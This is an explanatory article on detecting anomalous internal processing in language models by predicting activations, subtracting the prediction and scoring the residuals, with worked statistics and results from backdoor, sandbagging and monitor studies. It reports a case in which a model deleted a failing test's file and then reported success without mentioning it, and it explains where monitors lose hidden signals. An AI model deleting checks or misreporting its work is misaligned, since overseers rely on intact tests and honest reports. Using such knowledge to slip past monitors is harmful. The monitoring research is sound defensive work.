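# Subtracting what is predictable to detect anomalous cognition in AI models

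## The basic idea and the terms it needs

Several methods for detecting unusual processing inside an AI model predict the model's internal state, subtract the prediction, and search the remainder for anomalies. Researchers have tried them on hidden triggers planted in a model, deliberate underperformance in tests, and cheating during training. The methods differ mainly in where the prediction comes from, which largely determines whether subtraction makes a hidden signal easier to detect or removes it along with the background.

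A case from April 2026 illustrates the kind of cognition that has to be detected. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the safety report that accompanies a model) describes a training task in which the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test that had been passing. The model deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one, and later reported that all five target tests passed but did not mention the deletion. It never wrote about being graded. Anthropic then applied an activation verbalizer, a model trained to turn internal states into short English descriptions, and the descriptions mentioned a grader on roughly a tenth of the tokens. One description, just after the deletion, read "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'".

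Anthropic did not test whether these internal states affected what the model did, and its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that such descriptions can be wrong. Still, someone who read only the final message would have seen an ordinary success. Someone who looked directly at the raw internal states would have found mostly ordinary information, such as the text's subject, its language and how far along it is.

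### What an activation contains

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes at one layer and one token position. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) worked with some models whose activations have about 4,096 numbers each.

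Layers add to the vector they receive and do not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the rule, leaving out some rescaling, as

h(layer) = h(layer before) + attention output + MLP output

so the vector at any depth is the token's starting representation plus everything that the layers up to that point have written. This running vector is the residual stream. It is easy to confuse with a residual, which is what remains of an activation or a score after one subtracts a prediction. The residual stream exists in every transformer whether or not anybody is monitoring it. A residual exists only once somebody has chosen a predictor, meaning whatever supplies the expected value.

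Simple averages show how much of an activation is background. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) splits each activation into the overall mean, the average deviation at its position, the average deviation within its passage, and a residual. The passage averages clustered by topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the relative size of the position component averaged 0.84 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 0.14 in Meta's later Llama 2, on the same collection of web text. Correcting for position may therefore matter much more in some models than in others.

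Other researchers have found the same components with different methods. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) identifies separate groups of directions in GPT-2 Small that track position, topic and the current token. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) isolates directions tied to particular languages. Some of this background also persists through a text. Activations at different points in a text are correlated, more so in deeper layers. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) traces much of that correlation to features that stay active over long stretches, as we would expect features for topic to do.

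The visible output doesn't determine the activation either. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) groups late-layer activations by the token that came next in the text. In all but one of the models studied, 79 to 91% of the variance lay within the groups, so internal states followed by the same token still differed widely. An unusual process could account for some of this variation, but much of it is ordinary and could be mistaken for such a process.

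Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are two common tools for reading a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is false, and it normally needs labelled examples of that property. An SAE, which is trained without labels, learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from the few that are active. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the dictionary for some models held about 16,000 features, of which about 100 were active on a typical input.

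### The procedure in five steps

Suppose a company wants to check a coding agent for unusual processing at the moment it deletes a file.

1. Choose what to predict. Call it x. It might be the activation at a middle layer, at the token just after the deletion command.
2. Choose what to predict it from. Call this the conditioning information, c. It could be the position in the text, the topic, the activations at earlier tokens, or nothing at all.
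3. Fit a predictor, g, on a trusted set, meaning examples on which the model is believed to behave normally. A common way is to pick the g that makes the squared error smallest on average, and with enough data and a flexible enough g, that comes to the average activation among trusted cases sharing the same c. If anomalous examples have slipped into the data, which is called contamination, g will partly learn to predict them as well.
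4. Subtract. The residual is r = x - g(c).
5. Score the remainder. An anomaly score is a number that rises as a residual becomes less typical of the trusted set.

The length of r is the simplest score, but it weights all directions equally. Mahalanobis distance instead scales each direction by how much the trusted data vary along it. A residual of 3 units adds only 0.09 to the squared distance along a direction where the trusted data have a standard deviation of 10, but 36 where the standard deviation is 0.5. A small deviation can therefore outweigh a large one if it lies in a direction where the trusted data vary little, which is useful if an unusual process leaves only a faint trace.

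The main families of methods fill in x, c and g differently.

| Family | x, the thing predicted | c, what one predicts it from | g, the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from trusted activations | An activation | Nothing, the group of similar inputs it falls into, or the activation itself | The trusted mean, the group's mean, or an SAE's reconstruction |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | An activation, or the effect of internal components on the output | The input, treated as an ordinary case | An explanation or statistical model of how the output normally arises |
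| Comparison with a second model | The suspect model's activation | The same text | The second model's activation on that text |
| Prediction from context | The activation at the current token or layer | Activations at earlier tokens or layers | A regression or another learned predictor |
| Probes with nuisance variables removed | An activation or a probe's score | A nuisance variable | A regression on that variable |
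| Monitors that measure surprise | The next token or action | What came before it | A model's probabilities for what comes next |

A mechanistic anomaly occurs when an unusual internal process produces a normal-looking output. A nuisance variable is a property, such as text length or topic, that affects activations but that the detector is not meant to detect. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) receives as input the same activation it is supposed to predict, and it can serve as a predictor only because the few features it uses cannot encode everything in that activation.

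Surprise monitors fit the subtraction formula least well, because they have no vector to subtract. Their score is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what then occurred. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes signals of this kind as measuring how many bits the next token takes. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1024 takes 10. Surprisal is still related to the scores used by the other families. If trusted activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the negative log density of an activation is half its squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so a larger distance means a larger surprise.

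Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. AUROC does not give the number of false alarms. A detector whose threshold wrongly flags 5% of normal cases will flag 50,000 of every million normal transcripts, so if anomalies are rare, reviewers will have to read many false alarms for each real one.

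### Why look for deviations at all

The obvious alternative is to decide what bad behaviour looks like and search for it. Anthropic did this with the training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers listed concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the grading), found SAE features for each, and flagged transcripts on which those features were unusually active. The search found real cases, including one in which the model looked through the file system for files about scoring. But this method can miss anything that nobody thought to list. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) by using a Fourier transform. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect, so they would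 not have known to list it.

Labelled examples are also scarce. Chen and colleagues point out that new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and new kinds of harm keep appearing after a classifier has been trained. Good labels for deception are hard to get in the first place. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that calling a transcript strategically deceptive means making a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. A model that gives wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice may only be carrying out a trained response, and one that lies inside a fictional scenario may just be playing an assigned part.

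Methods that look for deviations can be fitted without such labels. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect model with a reference model matched to it on harmless text. It reports a signal for every type of hidden behaviour tested, using one pool of prompts built without knowledge of any trigger. The signal was large for planted backdoors (behaviours set off by a particular trigger) and modest for topic censorship in released Chinese models.

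When good labels exist, though, it is better to use them. On Llama 3 8B, Chen and colleagues' best detector fitted only on safe data reached an AUROC of 0.937, while a probe trained with labels reached 0.972. On the much smaller Qwen2 1.5B, the scores were 0.794 and 0.982. The case for looking at deviations is strongest for behaviour that nobody has thought to label.

The method also requires normal processing to be predictable from the chosen c, and the unwanted process to depart from that prediction. The evidence for the first requirement is fairly good. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, could explain up to 80% of an activation's variance using the activations before it. The second is much less certain, and Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) state it as a hypothesis in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer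 correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob, then fitted detectors on easy Alice cases. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC across detectors was 0.93 for addition. For judging the sentiment of a text, it was 0.53, so the detectors were barely better than guessing at telling the two behaviors apart, even though the model had learned both.

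### Unusual and harmful are different things

A high anomaly score means that the predictor did badly, whatever the reason. A first request in Finnish, a very long file or a strange but legitimate line of reasoning can all produce one. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 position paper, lists among its research problems how to tell whether an anomaly is a negligible nuisance or a possible hazard. Barez and colleagues still count false positives among the open difficulties of monitoring a model's internals.

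How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. *Trust The Typical* (2026) fits a detector to safe text alone and puts off-topic queries in the same class as toxic content and adversarial prompts. That may be sensible for a customer-service bot, whose operator wants to turn away all three, but for someone looking for deception, every off-topic query the detector flags is a false alarm.

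Johnston and colleagues ran into a subtler version of this problem. In their original data, every normal prompt used the name Alice and every anomalous one used Bob, so a detector could do well just by detecting that the name was not Alice. They then used 16 names of each kind and tested on names absent from the trusted set. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, detection was the same or worse on every task except modular addition, and much worse on many. Some of the earlier success had come from the names rather than the faulty reasoning the detector was meant to catch.

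These methods also miss harmful behavior that is normal for the model. If a model flatters its users all the time, the trusted set will be full of flattery, so flattery won't show up as a deviation from normal. Somebody also still has to review what the methods find. Even with its list of concepts, Anthropic had to discard groups of flagged transcripts in which a feature was active for uninteresting reasons, such as the model writing fiction.

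### How much to subtract

Predictor strength is how much of the data a predictor can account for, given its capacity, its inputs and the data it was fitted on. Up to a point, a stronger predictor reduces false alarms. If g is only the overall average, the effects of topic, language and position all stay in the residual, and the Finnish request gets a high score even though nothing is wrong. Adding these variables to c removes their effects from the residual.

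Past that point, over-subtraction can occur, meaning that the predictor starts to account for what one is looking for. For example, if g uses the activation at the previous token and the unusual process was already under way by then, the prediction will include that process and the subtraction will remove it.

The deleted test file shows how a better predictor could remove the signal along with the clutter. Anthropic found SAE features for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, and suspected that its SAE might have been too small to learn one. If so, an analyst who used that SAE as the predictor might find some trace of that awareness in the residual, the part the SAE failed to rebuild. A larger SAE that had learned the feature would rebuild that part too, so the residual would look cleaner but no longer contain the signal. A smaller residual alone therefore doesn't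 show whether the subtraction removed clutter or signal. An analyst can check with a planted-signal test, which adds a known anomaly before the subtraction and measures how much of it survives.

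## What a residual keeps and what it deletes

When the predictor is linear, we can calculate exactly how much of a hidden signal survives the subtraction. We model an activation as x = b + s, where b is the background, which varies from text to text, and s is a fixed vector that an unusual process adds. An analyst observes only x and wants a predictor that removes b and leaves s unchanged.

### Removing directions

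A common linear predictor finds the few directions along which trusted activations vary most and treats everything along them as background. In matrix form it is a projection P, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in the chosen subspace and drops the rest. With I as the identity matrix, the residual is

r = (I - P)x = (I - P)b + (I - P)s

The last term is all that remains of the signal s. If s lies inside the removed subspace, then Ps = s and the term is zero, however large s is. If s lies partly inside, the share of its energy (its squared length) that survives depends only on the angle between s and the subspace.

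Suppose the background varies independently along four perpendicular directions, with variances of 100, 25, 4 and 1, and the signal is s = (1, 2, 2, 0.5). An analyst removes the directions in order of decreasing variance.

| Directions removed | Signal energy left | Background variance left | Energy over variance | Share of signal energy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.25 | 130 | 0.07 | 100% |
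| 1 | 8.25 | 30 | 0.28 | 89% |
| 2 | 4.25 | 5 | 0.85 | 46% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 3% |

Removing two directions works best because it discards 96% of the background variance, although it also discards more than half of the signal's energy. Removing a third direction lowers the ratio from 0.85 to 0.25, even though the predictor then explains more of the variance (99%).

Removing one more direction helps only if the ratio of signal energy to background variance along it is below the current ratio for everything that is left. For the second direction the ratio is 4/25 = 0.16, below 0.28, so removal helps. For the third it is 4/4 = 1, above 0.85, so removal hurts. Applying this rule requires knowing s, which the analyst is still looking for. The variance explained depends only on the background, so the analyst can't use it to decide where to stop.

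Astronomers have the same problem when they look for planets beside bright stars, because light scattered inside the telescope forms speckles much brighter than the planet. In *Detection and Characterization of Exoplanets using Projections on Karhunen-Loève Eigenimages*, Pueyo (2016) added an artificial planet of known brightness to Hubble images and removed increasing numbers of speckle patterns. The planet stayed hidden when too few were removed, and was visible among leftover speckles when 50 were removed. Removing 200 to 400 eliminated the speckles but also much of the planet's light, so its estimated brightness was wrong by a factor of three. Pueyo calculated how the subtraction had changed the planet's signal and used this to correct the estimate to within about 5%.

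A lost signal doesn't by itself prove that the predictor contained it, since removing a large enough part of any activation will damage whatever is in it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) controls for this. The study predicts a language model's activations from fixed word vectors, which take no account of context, and tests which properties can still be read from the residual. It then repeats the test after removing a random subspace that accounts for the same fraction of the variance. If the random removal does equal damage, the loss comes from the amount removed rather than from overlap between the word vectors and the property.

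### Down-weighting instead of deleting

An analyst can also keep every direction and give the noisy ones less weight. Let S be the covariance matrix of the background, which records how much each direction varies and which directions vary together. If the analyst knows both S and the direction of s, the best linear score weights x by S⁻¹s. Its squared signal-to-noise ratio is

sᵀS⁻¹s = 1/100 + 4/25 + 4/4 + 0.25/1 = 1.42

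*A short overview of adaptive multichannel filters SNR loss analysis* (Besson, 2021) explains that no linear filter can do better than one with the right weights, whatever the noise distribution. With those weights, deleting directions can only lose information. Dropping the top two reduces the total to 1.25, and dropping three reduces it to 0.25. The noisiest direction contributes only 0.01, but a strong enough signal along it would still show up if the direction were kept. A projection would delete that signal at any strength.

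Usually nobody knows the direction of s. The natural substitute for the known-direction score is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which adds up the scaled deviations in every direction and is the basis of many detectors for language models. Most of those directions contain only noise. If the background in the four-direction example is Gaussian, the known-direction score has an AUROC of 0.80 and the Mahalanobis distance only 0.62. Deleting directions can help the Mahalanobis distance a little, because each direction kept adds noise to the total. Dropping the top two raises its AUROC to 0.63.

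The penalty for not knowing the signal's direction grows with the number of dimensions. For an activation with 4,096 numbers and a signal for which sᵀS⁻¹s is 100, the signal stands 10 standard deviations from the mean along the known direction, so detection is almost perfect. But the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal activation averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. The signal raises that average by 100, which gives an AUROC of about 0.78.

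These figures assume that S is known exactly, and in practice an analyst has to estimate it. For Gaussian noise, Besson gives the average share of the attainable signal-to-noise ratio that survives when K independent samples in N dimensions supply the estimate:

(K - N + 2) / (K + 1)

Half is lost when K = 2N - 3, which is 8,189 samples for 4,096 dimensions. Keeping 90% would take about 41,000 samples. Neighbouring tokens have correlated activations, so even more tokens would be needed. The directions of smallest variance are a particular problem because inverting S gives them the most weight and a small sample tends to underestimate their variance. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated variances away from their extremes. Robinson, Malinas and Hero derive a version for similar numbers of samples and dimensions in *High-Dimensional Covariance Shrinkage for Signal Detection*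 (2021).

### When the fitting data contain the signal

So far we have assumed the trusted set is clean. Now suppose a fraction p of its examples contain s, independently of the background. Let q = sᵀS⁻¹s. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance that an anomalous example with an average background would have if the fit used only clean data.

Contamination has two effects. The fitted mean moves by ps towards the anomalous examples, so their distance from it shrinks from s to (1 - p)s. The fitted covariance also grows along s, from S to S + p(1 - p)ssᵀ, so the detector treats variation in that direction as normal. Working out the inverse of the new covariance gives a squared distance of

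(1 - p)²q / (1 + p(1 - p)q)

For q = 100 and p = 0.1, this is 81/10 = 8.1. Strengthening the signal hardly helps, because it also inflates the fitted covariance. As q grows without limit, the expression approaches (1 - p)/p, which is 9 when a tenth of the data is contaminated. Even p = 0.01 reduces q = 100 to about 49. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, 10% contamination lowers the AUROC from 0.78 to about 0.52.

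Statisticians call this masking. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes how a group of deformed machine parts could shift the mean and covariance enough that each of them has a small Mahalanobis distance. In *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017), ordinary Mahalanobis distances on a set of wine measurements show three mild outliers, while a robust version shows eight. The robust version fits the mean and covariance to the most tightly clustered subset of the data, which limits the influence of outliers only while they are a minority and lie apart from the rest. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) still describes masking as a major difficulty in large datasets with growing contamination.

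Contamination does much less harm if the analyst knows the direction of s. Theiler and Foy, in *Effect of signal contamination in matched-filter detection of the signal*, studied how to detect gas plumes in aerial images that record many wavelengths. They proved that if the plume's strength is uncorrelated with the ground beneath it, including the plume in the covariance estimate does not change the best filter's direction. The extra variance along s rescales the scores without changing their order.

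But some correlation usually remains, and then the signal-to-clutter ratio levels off no matter how strong the plume becomes. In one simulation with a large plume, contamination cut the ratio by a factor of 12. When Theiler and Foy shuffled the pixels, which kept the scene's mean and covariance but removed most of the correlation, the ratio fell by only about 30%. A hidden behaviour that occurs mainly in one kind of text, such as code, would be closer to the unshuffled case.

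Small samples produce such correlations by chance. In Besson's analysis, if every training sample contains the signal at a randomly varying strength, the loss grows with the signal. With 16 dimensions, 32 samples and an attainable ratio of 100, the analyst keeps about 55% of that ratio on average when the training data are clean and, by Besson's formula, roughly 1% when they are contaminated. Knowing the direction therefore protects the analyst only when there are many samples and little correlation.

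Fitting data is hard to keep clean when the target of a search is unknown. Theiler, Foy and Fraser point out in *Nonlinear signal contamination effects for gaseous plume detection in hyperspectral imagery* that in a broad search nobody knows which pixels are free of the plume, so some contamination is inevitable. A developer who collects a trusted set from a model that may already have a hidden behaviour has the same problem.

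### What conditioning gives up

The trade-off is not peculiar to linear predictors. Let Y be the hidden property, such as whether the model has recognised that it is in a test. The mutual information I(Y;X) is the average number of bits that knowing the activation X provides about Y. If the conditioning information C is itself a function of X, then

I(Y;X) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C)

The last term is what X adds about Y once C is known. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove this identity in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and use it to measure what a word's context adds to the word itself. The identity implies that conditioning on C removes exactly the information C provides about Y. Suppose that Y is true half the time, that X determines it completely, and that C is a yes-or-no topic label that matches Y in 89% of cases. The label then provides half a bit of information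 about Y, so X adds only the other half bit once the topic is known. If the label were unrelated to Y, conditioning on it would remove nothing.

In a transformer, nearly everything an analyst might use as C meets the condition that C be a function of X. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard text-generating transformers, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. It also reports billions of comparisons on six models, in which no two prompts had the same activation. The proof doesn't cover deliberate rounding of the numbers, and somebody could construct exceptions by hand. Otherwise the activation determines the text so far, and therefore the topic, the length, the activations at earlier tokens and even a second model's activation on the same text.

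Conditioning on any of these can't increase the mutual information between the activation and Y. Subtraction still often makes detection easier, which must be because real detectors can't extract all the information in the activation.

### Subtracting a mean is not conditioning

A detector that conditions on c can use the value of c when judging x. Subtracting the average of x given c removes only c's effect on the mean. If a detector then scores the residual r without c, other differences between contexts can mislead it.

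For example, suppose residuals along some direction have a standard deviation of 5 in code and 0.5 in ordinary prose. A residual of 3 is unremarkable in code, but in prose it is six standard deviations from the mean. A detector with one threshold for both would either flag a lot of ordinary code or miss a very unusual passage of prose. Keeping c and scaling the residual separately for each context fixes this. Regressing a nuisance variable out of an activation has the same limitation, since linear regression removes only a linear shift in the mean.

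Researchers make a similar mistake when they subtract scores. To test whether an activation encodes a property beyond some baseline, they commonly train one probe on each and subtract the accuracies. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where this fails, using a hypothetical representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when it is not the usual one for that word. Such cases are rare, so a probe on the representation does worse than a probe on the word alone. The difference is therefore negative, even though the representation contains exactly the information that the word lacks.

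The remedy is to train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation together, then subtract the first probe's score from the second's. In RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, subtracting the baseline's score from the score of the representation alone had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. The new comparison showed that only the information available from the word itself faded, and that the part that depends on context persisted into the deeper layers. For a property measured on a continuous scale, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that the comparison reduces to the gain in R² (the share of variance explained) from adding the representation to the baseline.

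An analyst with some labelled cases can use the same comparison to check a subtraction. If x and c together predict Y much better than c alone, but r predicts Y badly, then the information was available, and either the subtraction removed it or the detector failed to use it.

### Predictability depends on the predictor

A transformer's forward pass, which computes probabilities for the next token from the text so far, is deterministic apart from tiny rounding differences. Randomness enters when the system picks a token, which then becomes part of the input. Anyone with the weights and the full text can therefore recompute every activation. If the predictor g is this same computation, the residual is zero for every activation, normal or anomalous.

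An activation is unpredictable only relative to a particular family of predictors, with particular inputs and fitting data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* uses a whole transformer as the predictor, which has enough capacity to copy the hidden behaviour. The method therefore relies on a fitting corpus without any triggers, so that training does not push the predictor to copy that behaviour.

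Mutual information doesn't account for such limits, because it includes whatever an analyst with unlimited computing power could extract. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted coded messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. They define V-information for such cases, where V is the set of predictors the analyst can use.

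The definition starts from the smallest average surprisal that any predictor in V can achieve. Write this as H_V(Y|X) for predictors that use X, and H_V(Y) for predictors that have no input. The usable information is the reduction:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it is the variance that linear regression explains, or R² before dividing by the total variance. A linear probe may therefore find little usable information in an activation that fully determines Y if the encoding is complicated enough. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes this point about nonlinear encodings in general.

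Processing data can increase V-information, but not mutual information. Decryption creates usable information, and subtraction can too. Suppose the topic of a text contributes an even number, chosen uniformly from 0 to 98, to one component of an activation, and the hidden property adds 1 when it is present. The component is odd exactly when the property is present, so it already contains all the information needed to detect the property. But a detector that can only compare the component with a threshold has an AUROC of 0.51, because the topic's contribution varies much more than the property's. If the analyst subtracts the topic's contribution, the residual is 0 or 1 and the same detector is perfect.

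The sum in the previous equation doesn't hold for limited predictors. In this example, a linear detector gets almost nothing about Y from x alone but one full bit from x and c together, even though c alone reveals nothing about Y. A better predictor can thus expose a hidden signal by doing part of the computation that the detector is too simple to do. A still stronger predictor that also accounted for the odd numbers would leave a residual of zero.

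An activation may contain information that is impractical to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies how to reconstruct the input text from GPT-2's activations. Only one text fits a given set of activations, so the difficulty is computing it efficiently. More generally, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) separates the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from what looks random to that observer. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom generator has a short, exact explanation, but no practical test can distinguish the output from noise without the secret key. A residual that looks like noise may therefore still contain a signal that the available detectors can't find.

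### Three routes to over-subtraction

A predictor can remove the wanted signal through overlap, contamination, or inputs that already carry the signal, and the remedy depends on which of these is responsible.

Overlap means that ordinary background varies along the same directions as the signal, which can happen even when the trusted set is clean. For a fixed linear predictor, the amount of signal lost is proportional to the signal, so an analyst can measure the loss with a planted-signal test and correct for it, as Pueyo did. Removing fewer directions, or down-weighting them, also helps. More clean data won't help, because the background really does vary along those directions.

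Contamination, where the fitting data contain the anomaly, changes the predictor itself. Astronomers call this self-subtraction, because the planet appears in the reference images and so is subtracted from itself. They use over-subtraction only for overlap. Pueyo shows that the loss from self-subtraction is no longer proportional to the signal, which makes it harder to correct. A planted-signal test that adds the anomaly only to the test examples would miss this loss. The analyst also has to add the anomaly to a plausible share of the fitting data, refit the predictor, and then measure how much of the anomaly remains.

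The last way subtraction can delete a useful signal is through the predictor's inputs. *Signal Cancellation Phenomena in Adaptive Antennas* (Widrow, Duvall and colleagues, 1982) describes a noise canceller with two inputs. The primary input contains a useful signal plus interference, and the reference input is supposed to contain only related interference. A filter reshapes the reference to match the interference, and the system subtracts the result. If some of the useful signal leaks into the reference, the filter passes it along and the system subtracts it too. The damage is minor when the leak is weak compared with the interference, and grows as the leak gets stronger.

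The same thing can happen when an analyst predicts each activation from the previous one. Suppose that, along some direction, ordinary activations carry over from token to token with a coefficient of 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 times the previous value cuts the background variance to 19% of its original level. When an unusual process first adds a signal s, the previous activation doesn't contain it, so all of s stays in the residual, and its energy relative to the background is about 5 times higher than before subtraction. At the next token, both activations contain s. Subtraction leaves 0.1s, which has 1% of the energy, so the ratio is 19 times lower than it would be without subtraction. The data used to fit the predictor already contained no signal, so a cleaner trusted set would make no difference. The analyst would have to detect the signal at the first token or predict from activations that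 came before the process began.

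## Distance from trusted activations

The simplest predictor has no inputs and predicts the average trusted activation every time. No signal can leak in through inputs, so over-subtraction can only come from overlap or contamination. But the predictor doesn't correct for anything about the text, so the detector has to rely on the covariance matrix to separate ordinary variation from unusual variation.

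### From trusted examples to an alarm

To build such a detector, an analyst first runs the model on the trusted set and saves its activations. A text of 1,000 tokens produces 1,000 activations at every layer, so the analyst must pick one or combine them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and added a Mahalanobis distance to its score. They tested the combination on seven kinds of failure absent from the training data, including jailbreaks, scheming and extreme flattery. Their threshold flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

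The guard model alone caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding the distance computed from the guard model's activation at the last token raised this to 44.8%. Averaging the activations over all tokens raised it only to 39.3%, and taking the largest value of each coordinate raised it only to 40.6%. The guard model outputs its verdict at the last token, so its training probably concentrates the relevant information there. The last token had no such advantage with activations from the original pretrained model.

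The analyst next computes the mean and covariance of the saved activations. If there are fewer examples than coordinates, the covariance matrix has no inverse. The analyst can then shrink the matrix, or ignore the correlations and keep only the variance of each coordinate. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) ignores the correlations, which makes it possible to fit a detector on only 200 examples. It scores the change from each layer to the next instead of the activation itself.

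Each layer now has its own distance, and the analyst has to combine these into one score. For its Mahalanobis baseline, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) fits a separate Gaussian at eight layers spread through a 26-layer model and combines the scores. Min and colleagues treated the layer distances as a new vector, with 28 to 48 entries depending on the model, and computed a second Mahalanobis distance on it, which accounts for which layers usually deviate together. Including every layer made sense because, in their tests, jailbreaks tended to cause the largest deviations in early layers, prompt injections (instructions hidden in content the model has to process) in middle layers, and backdoors mostly in the later half.

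Finally, the analyst sets a threshold, usually at a quantile of the scores on trusted examples. An analyst aiming for 1% false alarms, for instance, would use the 99th percentile. These examples must be held out of the fit, because each example used in the fit pulls the mean and covariance towards itself and so looks more normal than a new example would. With 32 layer distances, 200 Gaussian examples and no shrinkage, the squared distance averages 31.8 on the examples used in the fit and 38.6 on new examples from the same distribution.

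Min and colleagues scored each example after refitting the pooling step without it. They aimed for a 10% false alarm rate, but the average rates on their four models were between 12.5% and 15.7%. They still included the left-out example when computing each coordinate's mean and variance, which may explain part of the gap.

At those rates, the detector missed fewer than 1% of triggered backdoor prompts on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It failed on one backdoored version of Llama 3 8B, missing 77% of them. That model also produced the backdoor's output on clean prompts, so the examples meant to define normal behaviour already contained the anomaly. Min and colleagues excluded this case from their main average for Llama, but a developer who received such a model would not know to exclude it.

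### Richer descriptions of normal

A mean and a covariance describe a single bell-shaped cloud, and real activations may not form one. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) traces some of the method's failures in image classifiers to activations whose lengths vary in ways the fitted Gaussians do not reproduce. The method can also fail when the trusted activations form separate clusters, such as one for questions the model answers with "yes" and another for "no". The overall mean then lies in the empty space between the clusters, so an activation near that mean gets a distance near zero even though it resembles no trusted example.

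The local outlier factor handles clusters better. It keeps all the trusted activations and compares the density around a new activation with the density around its nearest neighbours. The score is high if the new activation lies apart from neighbours that are close together.

A normalizing flow is a network that learns a reversible transformation from activations to a simple distribution with independent coordinates. The detector can then score the transformed activations by their density under that distribution or by their Mahalanobis distance. With a sparse autoencoder, the detector can count the features that are active now but were never active on the trusted set. It can also compute a Mahalanobis distance on the feature values, treating them as independent.

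All of these predictors can capture more of the shape of normal data than a mean and a covariance can. If describing normal data too crudely were the main obstacle, they should detect more anomalies.

### Models with a known quirk

Comparing detectors requires knowing which process produced each answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made this possible in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using the Alice and Bob prompts that Johnston and colleagues later adapted. They fine-tuned eight models on twelve sets of two-choice questions and gave Bob a faulty rule for each set. In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. To judge whether a product review is positive, he only checks if it contains any of 2,000 positive words. This rule often gives the right answer, in which case the output looks normal even though an unusual process produced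 it.

Mallen and colleagues fitted their detector on easy Alice questions and tested whether it could tell hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the answer, collected the probes' outputs into one vector per question, and scored each vector by its Mahalanobis distance. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

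Johnston and colleagues split their 16 names of each kind to stop detectors from simply recognising the name. Their trusted set contained four of the Alice-like names and only questions from the easiest quarter of each task. The test used the other twelve names of each kind and questions from the hardest quarter. The detector therefore had to treat unfamiliar names and harder questions as normal while still flagging the faulty rule.

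The varied names made detection harder on most tasks. EleutherAI, the research group behind both studies, reported in its first update on the project that the names also hurt the method based on probe outputs. The researchers had thought that a good probe for the answer would ignore the name in the prompt.

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors in two settings. An online detector uses only the trusted set and scores each new case separately. An offline detector also uses the whole batch of unlabeled test cases. The table gives the average AUROC across tasks.

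| Setting | What the detector scores | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Activations | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Offline | Activations | Likelihood ratio | 0.828 | not reported |
| Online | Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Online | Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Online | Activations after a flow | Mahalanobis | not reported | 0.737 |
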